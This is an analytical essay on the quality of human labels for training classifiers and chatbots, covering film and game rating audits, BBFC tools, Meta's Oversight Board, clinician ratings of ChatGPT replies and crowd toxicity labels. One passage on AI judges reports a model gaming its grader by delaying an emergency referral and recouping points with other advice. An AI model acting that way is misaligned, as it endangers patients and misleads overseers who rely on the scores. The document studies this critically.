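The government accepted a decision as "broadly consistent" with the Board's if the rating was the same, or one step higher in a borderline case, and if the consumer advice came from an agreed list and described something in the film. A lower rating always failed, on the grounds that it would not protect consumers adequately.

All five of the higher ratings counted as borderline, so 122 of the 127 ratings, or 96%, matched the Board's or were acceptably strict. Four titles with the right rating failed because of their consumer advice, which left 118 broadly consistent decisions, or 93%. The Board rated both the first part of *La casa de papel* and *Alias Grace* MA 15+, and the tool's R 18+ for the former passed while its M for the latter failed.

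A company that wants to pass such a test has a reason to make its tool stricter. Suppose the tool can't tell whether the Board would rate a film PG or M. Let q be the probability that the Board would choose M, and let c be the probability that the film would count as borderline if the Board chose PG. An M then passes with probability q + (1 − q)c, while a PG passes with probability 1 − q. The M is the safer choice whenever

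q > (1 − c)/(2 − c)

If assessors never accept a stricter rating, c is 0 and the threshold is 50%. If they accept half of them, c is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 33%. Under the test, one lax rating is then as bad as two strict ones. In general, it is as bad as 1/(1 − c) strict ones.

Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) gives the results for a second random sample, taken from the tool's decisions in 2018.

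| | Pilot sample (127 titles) | 2018 sample (66 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating as the Board | 92% | 74% |
| One step higher | 4% | 20% |
| One step lower | 4% | 6% |
| Same or one step higher | 96% | 94% |
| Broadly consistent | 93% | 89% |

The share of exact matches fell by 18 percentage points, but the combined share of exact matches and stricter ratings hardly changed, because most of the lost matches became stricter ratings. Australian Classification's *Australia leading the way with Netflix on classification* told the public only that the tool had produced the same rating or one higher in 94% of titles. Assessors accepted 12 of the 13 stricter ratings. If they accepted stricter ratings at that rate for every uncertain film, a tool designed to pass their assessment would choose the higher rating whenever there was more than a 7% chance that the Board would choose it. They would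 presumably accept fewer stricter ratings for films that were clearly PG.

The rise in strict ratings is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but it does not prove that Netflix responded to the test, because the procedure also changed. In the pilot, Board members worked from the assessors' detailed reports and could choose to watch the film, while in 2018 they watched every title. They may have been more willing to accept the tool's rating when they had only read about the film.

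Counting a lax rating as the worse mistake is reasonable in principle, since many parents would rather miss a suitable film than have a child see a disturbing one. But overly strict ratings can keep suitable titles from children, because Netflix uses ratings in its parental controls and to help select titles for children's profiles. It would be clearer to measure the tool's accuracy first and then state how many strict errors are worth accepting to avoid one lax one. When the preference is built into the test, a tool can become stricter without its score getting worse.

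### Why the revocation rates are not error rates

In 2024–25 the Board revoked most of the Netflix ratings that it checked thoroughly. The figures for the four tools come from its annual report. The IARC figures include checks that the Board delegated to government staff.

| Tool | Decisions | Checked | Revoked | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Only advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
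| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often Netflix's tool is wrong, because the Board checks a rating thoroughly when it already suspects a mistake, or after a complaint or media coverage. Suppose 50 of a tool's 1,000 ratings are wrong. Reviewers check 45 that look suspicious and find that 30 are wrong. They revoke 67% of the ratings they check, although the tool's error rate is 5%.

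Companies can also use accredited classifiers, people who have completed official training and passed an exam. Their ratings do no better under this kind of check. In 2024–25 the Board looked briefly at all 2,958 of their decisions, checked 79 thoroughly and revoked 49 of those, or 62%. The 49 were less than 2% of all their decisions.

Many revocations leave the rating unchanged. The Board revoked 53 of the 66 decisions in the random 2018 sample, but in 36 of those cases it changed only the consumer advice. Netflix's *Review of Australia's classification regulation* (2020) criticizes this and gives examples. One is *Angela's Christmas*, which the tool and the Board both rated G. The tool warned that some scenes might scare very young children, and the Board replaced the warning with the word "General", though some parents would probably have preferred the warning.

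Amazon's tool can appear stricter or more lenient than the Board, depending on which decisions are compared. Before the Australian Government approved the tool, tests found that it matched the Board in 95% of comparisons and was stricter in the other 5%. In 2024–25, the Board changed five Amazon ratings and raised four of them, so the tool had been too lax in those four cases. Both results can be true because the Board had thoroughly checked only 22 of 3,907 decisions.

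### What a model would learn from the corrections

Corrected decisions would cause several problems if a developer used them carelessly as training data, even though each one usefully pairs a tool's mistake with an expert's answer.

If the model were trained on the 45 checked ratings in the example above to predict whether a rating needs correcting, it would predict that two in three do. If it were trained on all 1,000, with every unchecked rating labelled correct, it would learn to classify the 20 undiscovered errors as correct. And if the developer labelled every revoked rating as wrong, the model would learn from Netflix's 2024–25 record to classify 22 ratings as wrong even though the Board had left them unchanged.

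Training a model only on the Board's replacement ratings does not solve the problem, even though each one is a proper Board decision. Suppose ten films have identical tags, and the Board would rate eight of them PG and the other two M because those two have a frightening tone that the tags don't capture. The tool rates all ten PG. Parents complain about the two frightening films, and the Board changes both to M. A model trained only on the tags and the corrected ratings will rate every film with those tags M, which is wrong for eight out of ten.

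Choosing which titles to check by a feature in the model's input does less harm. If reviewers check more shooting games than puzzle games but pick at random within each genre, a model given the genre can still learn the right average rating for each. Reviewers for IARC deliberately concentrate on first-person shooters, gore and simulated gambling, which is a sensible way to protect children with limited staff. But within those categories, they may still choose the games that look most suspicious.

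Labels also go out of date when the standard changes. Since September 2024, Australian games that sell random rewards such as loot boxes must be rated at least M, and games with simulated gambling must be rated R 18+. The number of R 18+ ratings from the IARC tool rose from 1,944 to 7,501 in a year, probably largely because of this change. If the Board correctly rated a casino game PG in 2023, that rating would now be an incorrect label for training a model.

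Random audits avoid the selection effect, but they use up staff time on titles whose ratings nobody doubts. As a compromise, auditors in the government's 2015–16 IARC pilot sampled similar numbers of games from each rating, so that they would see enough games with rare ratings. They then weighted the results by how common each rating was, and estimated that the tool put games in the same category as the Board about 81% of the time.

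### Labels from people with a stake in the rating

The IARC tool rates a game from its developer's answers to a questionnaire, without examining the game itself. Australian Classification's *Use the IARC Global Rating Tool* explains that developers fill in the questionnaire when they set up a game on a participating online store. The tool's rules convert the answers into a separate rating for each participating country or region, so one set of answers can produce a PG in Australia and a 12 in Europe.

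Developers have a reason to play down violence or sex, since a lower rating opens a game to more customers. Before the pilot, the department saw undeclared content as one of the main risks. But the 432 random audits and some targeted ones turned up only three cases where a developer had left out content that would have raised the rating.

Exaggeration was far more common. The developer of *Whack a Mole* declared blood and gore that the auditor could not find. The developer of *Train War Sniper 3D* declared a high level of gore, which produced an R 18+ rating, but the Board considered the violence moderate and rated the game M. Some developers answered yes to the question about blood and gore when only a few spots of blood were visible.

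The department asked developers why they had overstated their games' content, but few replied. It suggested caution, cultural differences and confusion over advertisements as possible reasons. Caution may also have been in developers' interest, because a developer who hides violence risks having the store remove the game, while one who exaggerates it loses only some younger customers. In that case, developers might become less cautious if stores stopped enforcing the rules.

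Some errors came from things the developers could not have known. Many free games show advertisements for other games, and these advertisements can change every time someone plays. The Board counts any advertisement it sees as part of the game, so an advertisement for a gambling game could raise the rating from G to M. Advertisements were the reason for most of the higher ratings needed by randomly audited G games.

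In 2024–25, reviewers raised 1,892 IARC ratings and lowered only 300. This does not necessarily contradict the developers' tendency to exaggerate, because the later checks focused on risky games and the new gambling rules had raised the required rating for some of them. For the same reasons, we cannot tell from these figures whether developers as a whole have become less honest.

The BBFC applied the same idea to videos that people upload to websites. With NICAM, the Dutch ratings institute, it developed You Rate It, a short questionnaire about a video's content that the uploader or viewers can fill in. The tool then calculates a rating for each country. An uploader knows what is in the video but may want a large audience. Viewers have less to gain from a low rating, but they chose to watch the video and answer the questions. Comparing the two sets of answers could reveal uploaders who understate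 what their videos contain. Agreement would be less informative, because a video's fans may be as relaxed about its content as its maker is.

### A British archive as training data

For the BBFC's own film ratings, compliance officers watch each title and apply published guidelines. The BBFC revises these guidelines every four or five years after research with more than 10,000 people in the UK. This research ties the BBFC's standard to a specific population more directly than the Australian Board's membership does for its standard, although the public only helps set the general rules and does not rate individual scenes.

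In June 2023 the BBFC announced a prototype that identifies and tags content issues, developed with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The model learned from examples, unlike tools that apply rules to people's answers. Edebol, Mann and Ting (2023) described its training in a talk, *Harnessing 110 years of insights*, which the BBFC (2023) advertised as a way to draw on its archive. The team took more than 1,600 films, some only in part, cut them into 30-second clips and paired each clip with the officers' tags. From the images, the sound and a speech transcript, the model predicts whether a clip contains any of six issues, such as violence or discrimination, and usually how strong each issue is.

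In one clip from a horror film, a character pokes a stick into some goo while a bird screams. The officers had recorded no violence, but the model predicted very strong violence, perhaps because the scene looked and sounded like a stabbing. More examples should help with such errors.

Context is harder for the model to learn, because officers watch the whole film and take its tone into account, while the model gets half a minute at a time. If a punch counts as mild in a comedy and strong in a drama about domestic abuse, and the two clips look alike, the model will learn a rating in between. The first version used only films in English, which also limited what it could learn.

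The BBFC reported that the prototype was 80% accurate at identifying issues in early tests. As with METHAD's 75%, how good that is depends on how common each answer was.

Another BBFC tool, which the BBFC (2025) calls CLEARD, uses the data from one expert viewing to work out ratings for several countries. The 2023 announcement describes an age-rating tool of this kind that learns how issues relate to ratings and builds a list of rules. Dreamix's *BBFC International Classification Project* traces the BBFC's international rating project to its archive of officers' records. Mira instead scans the video itself and records the type, strength and timing of each issue. In October 2025 the BBFC began a one-year project to turn Mira from a prototype into a finished product.

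The BBFC first used AI for actual British classifications when it rated HBO Max's catalogue ahead of the service's UK launch in March 2026. *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (Roseveare, 2026) reports that the tool flagged possible issues and that compliance officers decided every rating. They finished the catalogue in six months. The BBFC estimates that the job would previously have taken 1,570 officer working days. The trade publication Broadcast adds that the BBFC had tested the tool on nine content issues.

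Both reports say that the BBFC does not train the tool on the content being classified. This is consistent with training on the BBFC's older archive. However, neither report identifies the HBO Max tool as Mira or as the 2023 prototype, so the account of the 1,600 films may not apply to it.

If the BBFC later wanted to train a model on such decisions, it would need to know how the officers had worked. Officers who concentrate on the scenes the tool flagged will correct false alarms but may overlook issues the tool missed. Their records would then make the tool look better than it is, and a model trained on them would learn to miss the same issues. To find out how often this happens, the BBFC could have officers watch a random sample of titles in full, without seeing the tool's output.

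### Meta's Oversight Board and its reasoned rulings

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, produces far fewer verdicts than age-rating boards do, and much longer ones. It receives hundreds of thousands of appeals in a typical year and publishes decisions on a few dozen cases, which it chooses for their difficulty and wider importance. Each full ruling explains how Meta's rules, its stated values and human rights standards apply to the post.

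One of the Oversight Board's first rulings, in January 2021, concerned an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's automated system had removed the post for nudity, even though the rules allowed such images for raising awareness of breast cancer. The Board overturned the removal. A model given only the label "acceptable" for this post might learn that nudity is generally allowed. The ruling also gives the exception and the reason for it, which a developer could use to write criteria for a good decision, as the philosophers did for MoReBench, or to write similar cases in which one changed detail reverses the outcome.

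The reasons could also guide a model that reads a written policy. This use has become more relevant as platforms adopt language models. The Oversight Board's October 2026 inquiry is about language models in content moderation.

As a training set, however, the rulings would be small and badly skewed. The Oversight Board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of its published cases, as expected, because it looks for decisions that raise serious doubts. A model trained on these outcomes alone would learn that Meta is usually wrong, just as a model trained on Australian revocations would learn to treat most ratings as wrong. The rulings contain few of the obvious cases that make up most of a moderator's work, such as plain spam or harmless holiday photographs. They would also leave most combinations of rule and language without an example. A platform with 20 rules and 50 languages has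 1,000 combinations, so 300 rulings would leave at least 700 uncovered.

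## Averaged clinician ratings of chatbot replies

A company that runs a chatbot needs judgements on thousands of replies, far more than a board could discuss. It can instead ask professionals to rate replies separately and combine their ratings. In 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors to change how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may harm themselves, or who have become emotionally dependent on it (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

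### Written guides and clinicians' contributions

OpenAI writes guides, called taxonomies, that each describe a type of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired replies to it. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. When a user seems deluded, the model should show empathy without affirming the delusion. In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do this, and suggests calming exercises and people to contact.

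Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies. Each of the 170 clinicians did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and giving general advice.

OpenAI says the taxonomies helped it train the model and track its behaviour. Its announcement does not say whether the clinicians' ideal replies became training examples or their safety ratings became training labels. It reports the ratings only as a comparison between models and does not explain how OpenAI combined several ratings of one reply. Clinicians may therefore have influenced training mainly through the text of the taxonomies. A mistake in a taxonomy could affect every reply it covers, rather than the single reply affected by a mistaken rating.

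### Three measures of the improvement

OpenAI estimates that in users' real conversations, the October 2025 model gave undesired replies 65% to 80% less often than the August version. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found smaller reductions, of 39% to 52%. OpenAI also ran automated tests, which AI models graded, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

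| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in live traffic, compared with August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies the clinicians reviewed | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Replies that passed the automated test, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

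The estimates from live traffic depend on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found all of these but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other messages, about half of the messages it flagged would be false alarms.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail independently on one prompt in ten. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%, although they are equally good. The clinicians' comparison relies least on automated detection and grading, but it also used conversations chosen for their difficulty. None of the three measured what happened to users afterwards.

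Clinicians' work for OpenAI grew in 2026. For an update in May, they advised on when ChatGPT should keep a short note about signs of danger in earlier conversations, and how long it should use the note. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% after the update. By June, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies on health. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that their feedback becomes written criteria for measuring replies. In September, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test covering a wider range of mental health conversations, which the company had developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

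In an outside evaluation in August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce tested 77 model versions from several companies in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians who judged the same reply for OpenAI's 2025 project agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on the share of replies that were undesirable, which OpenAI did not publish. At 74% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if half the replies were undesirable and 0.19 if a fifth were.

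HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, also relies on physicians, who judged whether replies met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and that an AI grader agreed with physicians about as well. Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed 60,896 judgements themselves and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. That implies 77.5% agreement, which is above OpenAI's range, probably because OpenAI used a score that gives the rarer "not met" judgements as much weight as the "met" ones.

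Few of these splits arose because some physicians were generally stricter than others, as differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28% of cases where a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13% where the medical question itself was uncertain, the same as where nothing was uncertain. Developers could therefore prevent some disagreement by giving raters more context, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. More raters would also help, because 94% of cases had exactly two, so a vote could not settle a split.

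Clinicians can agree well on safety questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each chatbot conversation on several aspects of safety, and their agreement was 0.77 after correction for chance. An AI judge agreed with them about as well. But the most common disagreement between two clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which average to a middling score that neither clinician gave.

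### What happens to a split when ratings are combined

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined where such disagreements come from. Three psychiatrists practised with shared rating scales for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies for eight qualities. The team measured reliability as the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56, as expected when averaging reduces random error.

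Interviews showed that part of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. A third gave great weight to the user's culture and wanted the chatbot to state its limits. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and hallucinations, and least about replies on ADHD.

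The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for how well they stated the chatbot's limits, because few reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the first gave a 4. Averaging the two ratings gives those 163 replies a 3, a rating neither psychiatrist chose for them.

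This average also gives the psychiatrists unequal influence. The third psychiatrist gave nearly every reply the same score, which lowers all the averages by a similar amount and hardly affects which replies rank highest. A reward model trained on the averages would mostly learn the other two psychiatrists' preferences. Its training data would also include few replies with the explicit reminder, much as METHAD's included few patients who refused a beneficial treatment.

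A sample of three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot show how common each outlook is. Similarity among the replies may also partly explain the low reliability, because this measure falls when items are much alike, even if raters differ only slightly. Still, the interviews give a reason for the largest gap between raters, and more practice with the scales would probably not close that gap.

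A majority vote hides such a split completely. Suppose five clinicians judge two replies to a user who mentions suicidal thoughts. All five accept the reply that urges the user to call a crisis line now. Three accept the reply that keeps the user talking and mentions the crisis line at the end, but two reject it as too slow. Both replies get the label "acceptable", so a model trained on these labels learns to rate the two replies as equally safe.

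The mean distinguishes the two replies, which score 1.0 and 0.6. But a mean of 0.6 could come from clinicians who firmly disagree with each other, or from clinicians who are all unsure and would each accept the reply six times out of ten. Asking the same clinicians again later would help show which is the case.

### Biases that a larger panel keeps

If clinicians in general favour referral to a professional more than they should under the target standard, averaging the ratings of 170 clinicians does not correct for it. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers may judge replies differently.

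Recruitment can add another bias. Clinicians who think chatbots should not talk to people in crisis may be less willing to rate a chatbot's replies, and their absence would make the panel more favourable to such conversations than the profession as a whole. OpenAI's wider network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists has practised in 60 countries, which should reduce country-specific biases but not bias from who agrees to work for an AI company.

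Developers can also lose part of a profession's standard by keeping only what raters agree on. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project to train and test therapy chatbots, had clinical raters score conversations on an established scale for cognitive therapy. It dropped two items on which agreement was 0.35 or lower, partly to make the reward easier to learn. These were guided discovery, in which a therapist uses questions to help patients examine their own beliefs, and the use of cognitive behavioural techniques. The remaining labels are more consistent, but a chatbot trained on them gets no direct reward for two skills that the scale treats as part of good therapy.

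### Whether laypeople can replace experts

Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers have long asked how many untrained raters it takes to match one expert. In an early study, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate the emotions in each of 100 news headlines, and compared the results with ratings from six experts. The 7,000 crowd ratings cost two dollars in total. On average, it took four crowd workers together to agree with the experts as well as one expert agreed with the others. Anger took two workers and surprise took nine, but even ten were not enough for fear.

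*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. The average rating of eight laypeople, balanced between the political parties and told who had published the article, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

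These comparisons flatter the laypeople somewhat, because an average of experts contains less random error than one expert's ratings and is easier to match. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns about this effect. On one quality, its two experts agreed with each other at only 0.40, while two AI judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. In the fact-checking study, if the three experts' ratings were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average means one of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker:

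0.66 × √[(1 + 2 × 0.62)/3] ≈ 0.57

That is slightly below the fact-checkers' 0.62 with one another, though still impressive for people who read only a few lines.

A number such as "four laypeople per expert" cannot simply be scaled up if laypeople share a bias. Suppose an expert's ratings have no bias and an error variance of 1, while a layperson's have a variance of 4. Without any bias, four laypeople match one expert and twenty match five. Now suppose that all laypeople also rate replies 0.5 too high. The mean squared error of n laypeople is then

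0.5² + 4/n

Six laypeople still match one expert. But five experts have a mean squared error of 0.2, and no number of laypeople can match that, because theirs never falls below 0.25.

On factual tasks, evidence can reveal such a bias. In another task that Snow and colleagues set, experts labeled the word "president" in a sentence about Egypt as meaning the head of a company. Nine out of ten crowd workers rejected that label, and the researchers checked and found that it was wrong. If nine out of ten laypeople reject clinicians' view of how blunt a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, there is no similar way to check who is right. Evidence about what helps users would inform the answer, but people would still have to weigh safety against other values, such as the user's freedom to decide. A large lay panel gives a more precise estimate of lay opinion, which helps only if the labels are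 meant to reflect lay opinion.

Choosing laypeople is also harder for moral questions. Allen and colleagues knew that politics could distort judgements of news, so they balanced their raters by party. For a moral question, developers may not know whether to balance religion, age, experience of mental illness or something else. The lay ratings also worked less well on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Given one true article and one that was not, 26 laypeople rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time if they had not. Many moral questions put to clinicians also divide experts.

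### AI-generated labels in place of clinicians' labels

Developers can also replace clinicians with an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) discusses several clinical models trained on such judges' scores. None of the studies prospectively compared the effects of AI-generated and clinician-generated training labels using clinical measures independent of the judge. The closest, ClinAlign, compared physician-revised criteria with automatically drafted ones, but only on benchmarks.

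A judge can agree with clinicians in most cases and still miss the unsafe ones. In an invented example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 medical notes but misses all five unsafe ones. They also cite a study in which judges that were asked only for a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. Training can make such a weakness worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge misses. In one study, a model could delay telling a patient to call the emergency services and make up the lost points by adding other advice.

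Abou Mrad and colleagues propose training two models that differ only in where their labels come from. One would learn from the judge's labels, and the other from labels that clinicians wrote or independently settled. Both would use the same base model, cases, number of labels, training method and computing power. Assessors would then compare the models' replies on cases not used in development, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Before the test, the researchers would set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in clinical quality they would accept. If the margin were two more missed emergencies per hundred, the judge's labels would count as an adequate substitute only if the data ruled out a larger loss.

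The result could still depend on which clinicians assess the replies. Assessors who share the standard of the first psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study might prefer a different model from assessors who share the third's. Abou Mrad and colleagues want reports on AI judges to show separate results for cases on which clinicians disagree, and to state whether other defensible labels would change the conclusions.

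## Crowd workers and the training of toxicity classifiers

English Wikipedia's discussion pages received about 63 million comments between 2004 and 2015, far more than any panel of professionals could read. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowd workers to label personal attacks in a small share of these comments, then trained a classifier to label the rest. Wulczyn worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and Thain and Dixon worked for Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Much of the later research relied on Jigsaw's datasets and tools.

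### Wikipedia Detox and Civil Comments

Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments contained an attack, so the team took 37,611 random comments and added 78,126 that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. At least ten workers rated each of the 115,737 comments. Researchers call the dataset Wikipedia Detox.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. They also removed roughly the worst 2% of workers, those who answered fewer than 70% of a set of test questions correctly. Such checks catch careless workers, but they can also remove people whose idea of an attack differs from the researchers'. Agreement among the remaining workers was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

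The team trained some classifiers on each comment's majority label and others on the share of raters who saw an attack. It compared them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless comment. The best type of classifier was better even at predicting the majority label when it learned from shares, with an AUC of 0.966 instead of 0.959. Its scores also followed the actual share of raters more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.59.

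Wulczyn and colleagues tested a classifier on 8,000 comments, each rated by twenty crowd workers. It predicted the combined answer of ten workers better than the average of three other workers did. The classifier was therefore a good substitute for the crowd, but it may not have judged well whether comments broke Wikipedia's rule against personal attacks. The researchers knew little about their 4,053 workers and warned that the Wikipedia community might understand "personal attack" differently.

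Civil Comments is much larger, with about 1.8 million comments that readers posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowd workers rate each comment very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), up to ten workers rated most comments. The dataset stores the share of workers who called each comment toxic. For 450,000 comments, workers also recorded which identities were mentioned. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality.

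### What Perspective learned

Jigsaw and a Google team built Perspective, a free service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. It launched in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The early classifier learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Borkan and colleagues presented Civil Comments as a test set, and Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition based on it. The open-source classifier Detoxify later learned from the data of Jigsaw's competitions, so the crowd's labels were also used to train tools outside Jigsaw.

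Perspective's first version treated some group names as signs of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic. When they paired a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" with a toxic sentence about another group, the model scored the toxic one higher only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The figure for "gay" was 57%.

As with keyword searches, such errors can arise even when every label is right, because people used these words so often in insults. Jigsaw added harmless training examples, most of them short, that contained the affected words. In the sixth version, the two figures rose to 91% and 84%, but the improvement was much smaller on real comments of all lengths.

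The instructions to raters caused a different problem. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions let raters apply the label if either condition held. A rude joke that everyone enjoys does not meet the public definition, but a rater who followed the instructions could mark it as toxic, and adding more raters would not have corrected this.

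### African American English, from label to classifier

African American English is a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that outsiders consider offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the effect of these expressions through two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. One had about 25,000 tweets with at least three ratings each, and the other had 100,000 tweets with five each.

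Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. These correlations alone don't prove that the raters were wrong, because the tweets in both collections were found using lists of hateful terms and may have been unusually hostile.

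The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier called 46% of the tweets in African American English that raters had not labelled offensive offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in English typical of White Americans. The second classifier wrongly called 26% of the tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of White Americans. These errors are measured against the raters' labels, so they add to any bias in the labels themselves.

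Overall accuracy hid the problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, probably because raters had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and the classifier labelled nearly all of them offensive too. It missed 7.9% of the tweets in White-aligned English that raters had labelled offensive, compared with 1.1% for African American English.

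The gap remained on tweets from outside the training collections. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, and White-aligned tweets 18.5%. In another set, written by 374 African American and 3,184 White users who had stated their race, the averages were 20% and 13.5%. The gap is probably smaller there because many African Americans do not tweet in the dialect. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group, and Sap and colleagues say that testing this would require deep knowledge of how each group swears.

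Perspective gave the harmless sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. But pairs like this exaggerate the average effect of dialect. In a random sample of 100,000 tweets, the correlation between Perspective's scores and African American English was only 0.06.

### Telling raters about the dialect

Part of the bias might disappear if raters knew how the speaker's community uses a word. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. A control group of 110 workers saw only the text. Another 143 saw the text and its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the text and the likely race of its author.

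When workers were asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of answers in the control group were "yes", compared with 33% when the task mentioned the tweet's dialect and 30% when it mentioned the writer's race. When they were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the share fell from 27% to 23% and 18%. Only the effect of race was statistically significant for this second question.

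Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples. Some workers may have changed their minds, while others may have followed the instruction or tried not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were White, so the experiment cannot show how speakers of the dialect would have answered. It also did not include training a classifier on the labels to see how much of the gap would close.

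### Raters from the groups that comments mention

Developers can recruit members of a community as raters instead of describing its standards to outsiders. Earlier research had found that groups of raters differ; on Wikipedia Detox, for example, women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, two thirds of them about African Americans or LGBTQ people. The raters were Americans in three pools: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500 ratings across all comments.

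The average differences between the pools were small. The control pool's odds of choosing a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The gap was largest for threats, where the control pool's odds of seeing one were 0.82 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.71 times the African American pool's. If African American raters saw a threat in 2% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 1.4%. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to see insults.

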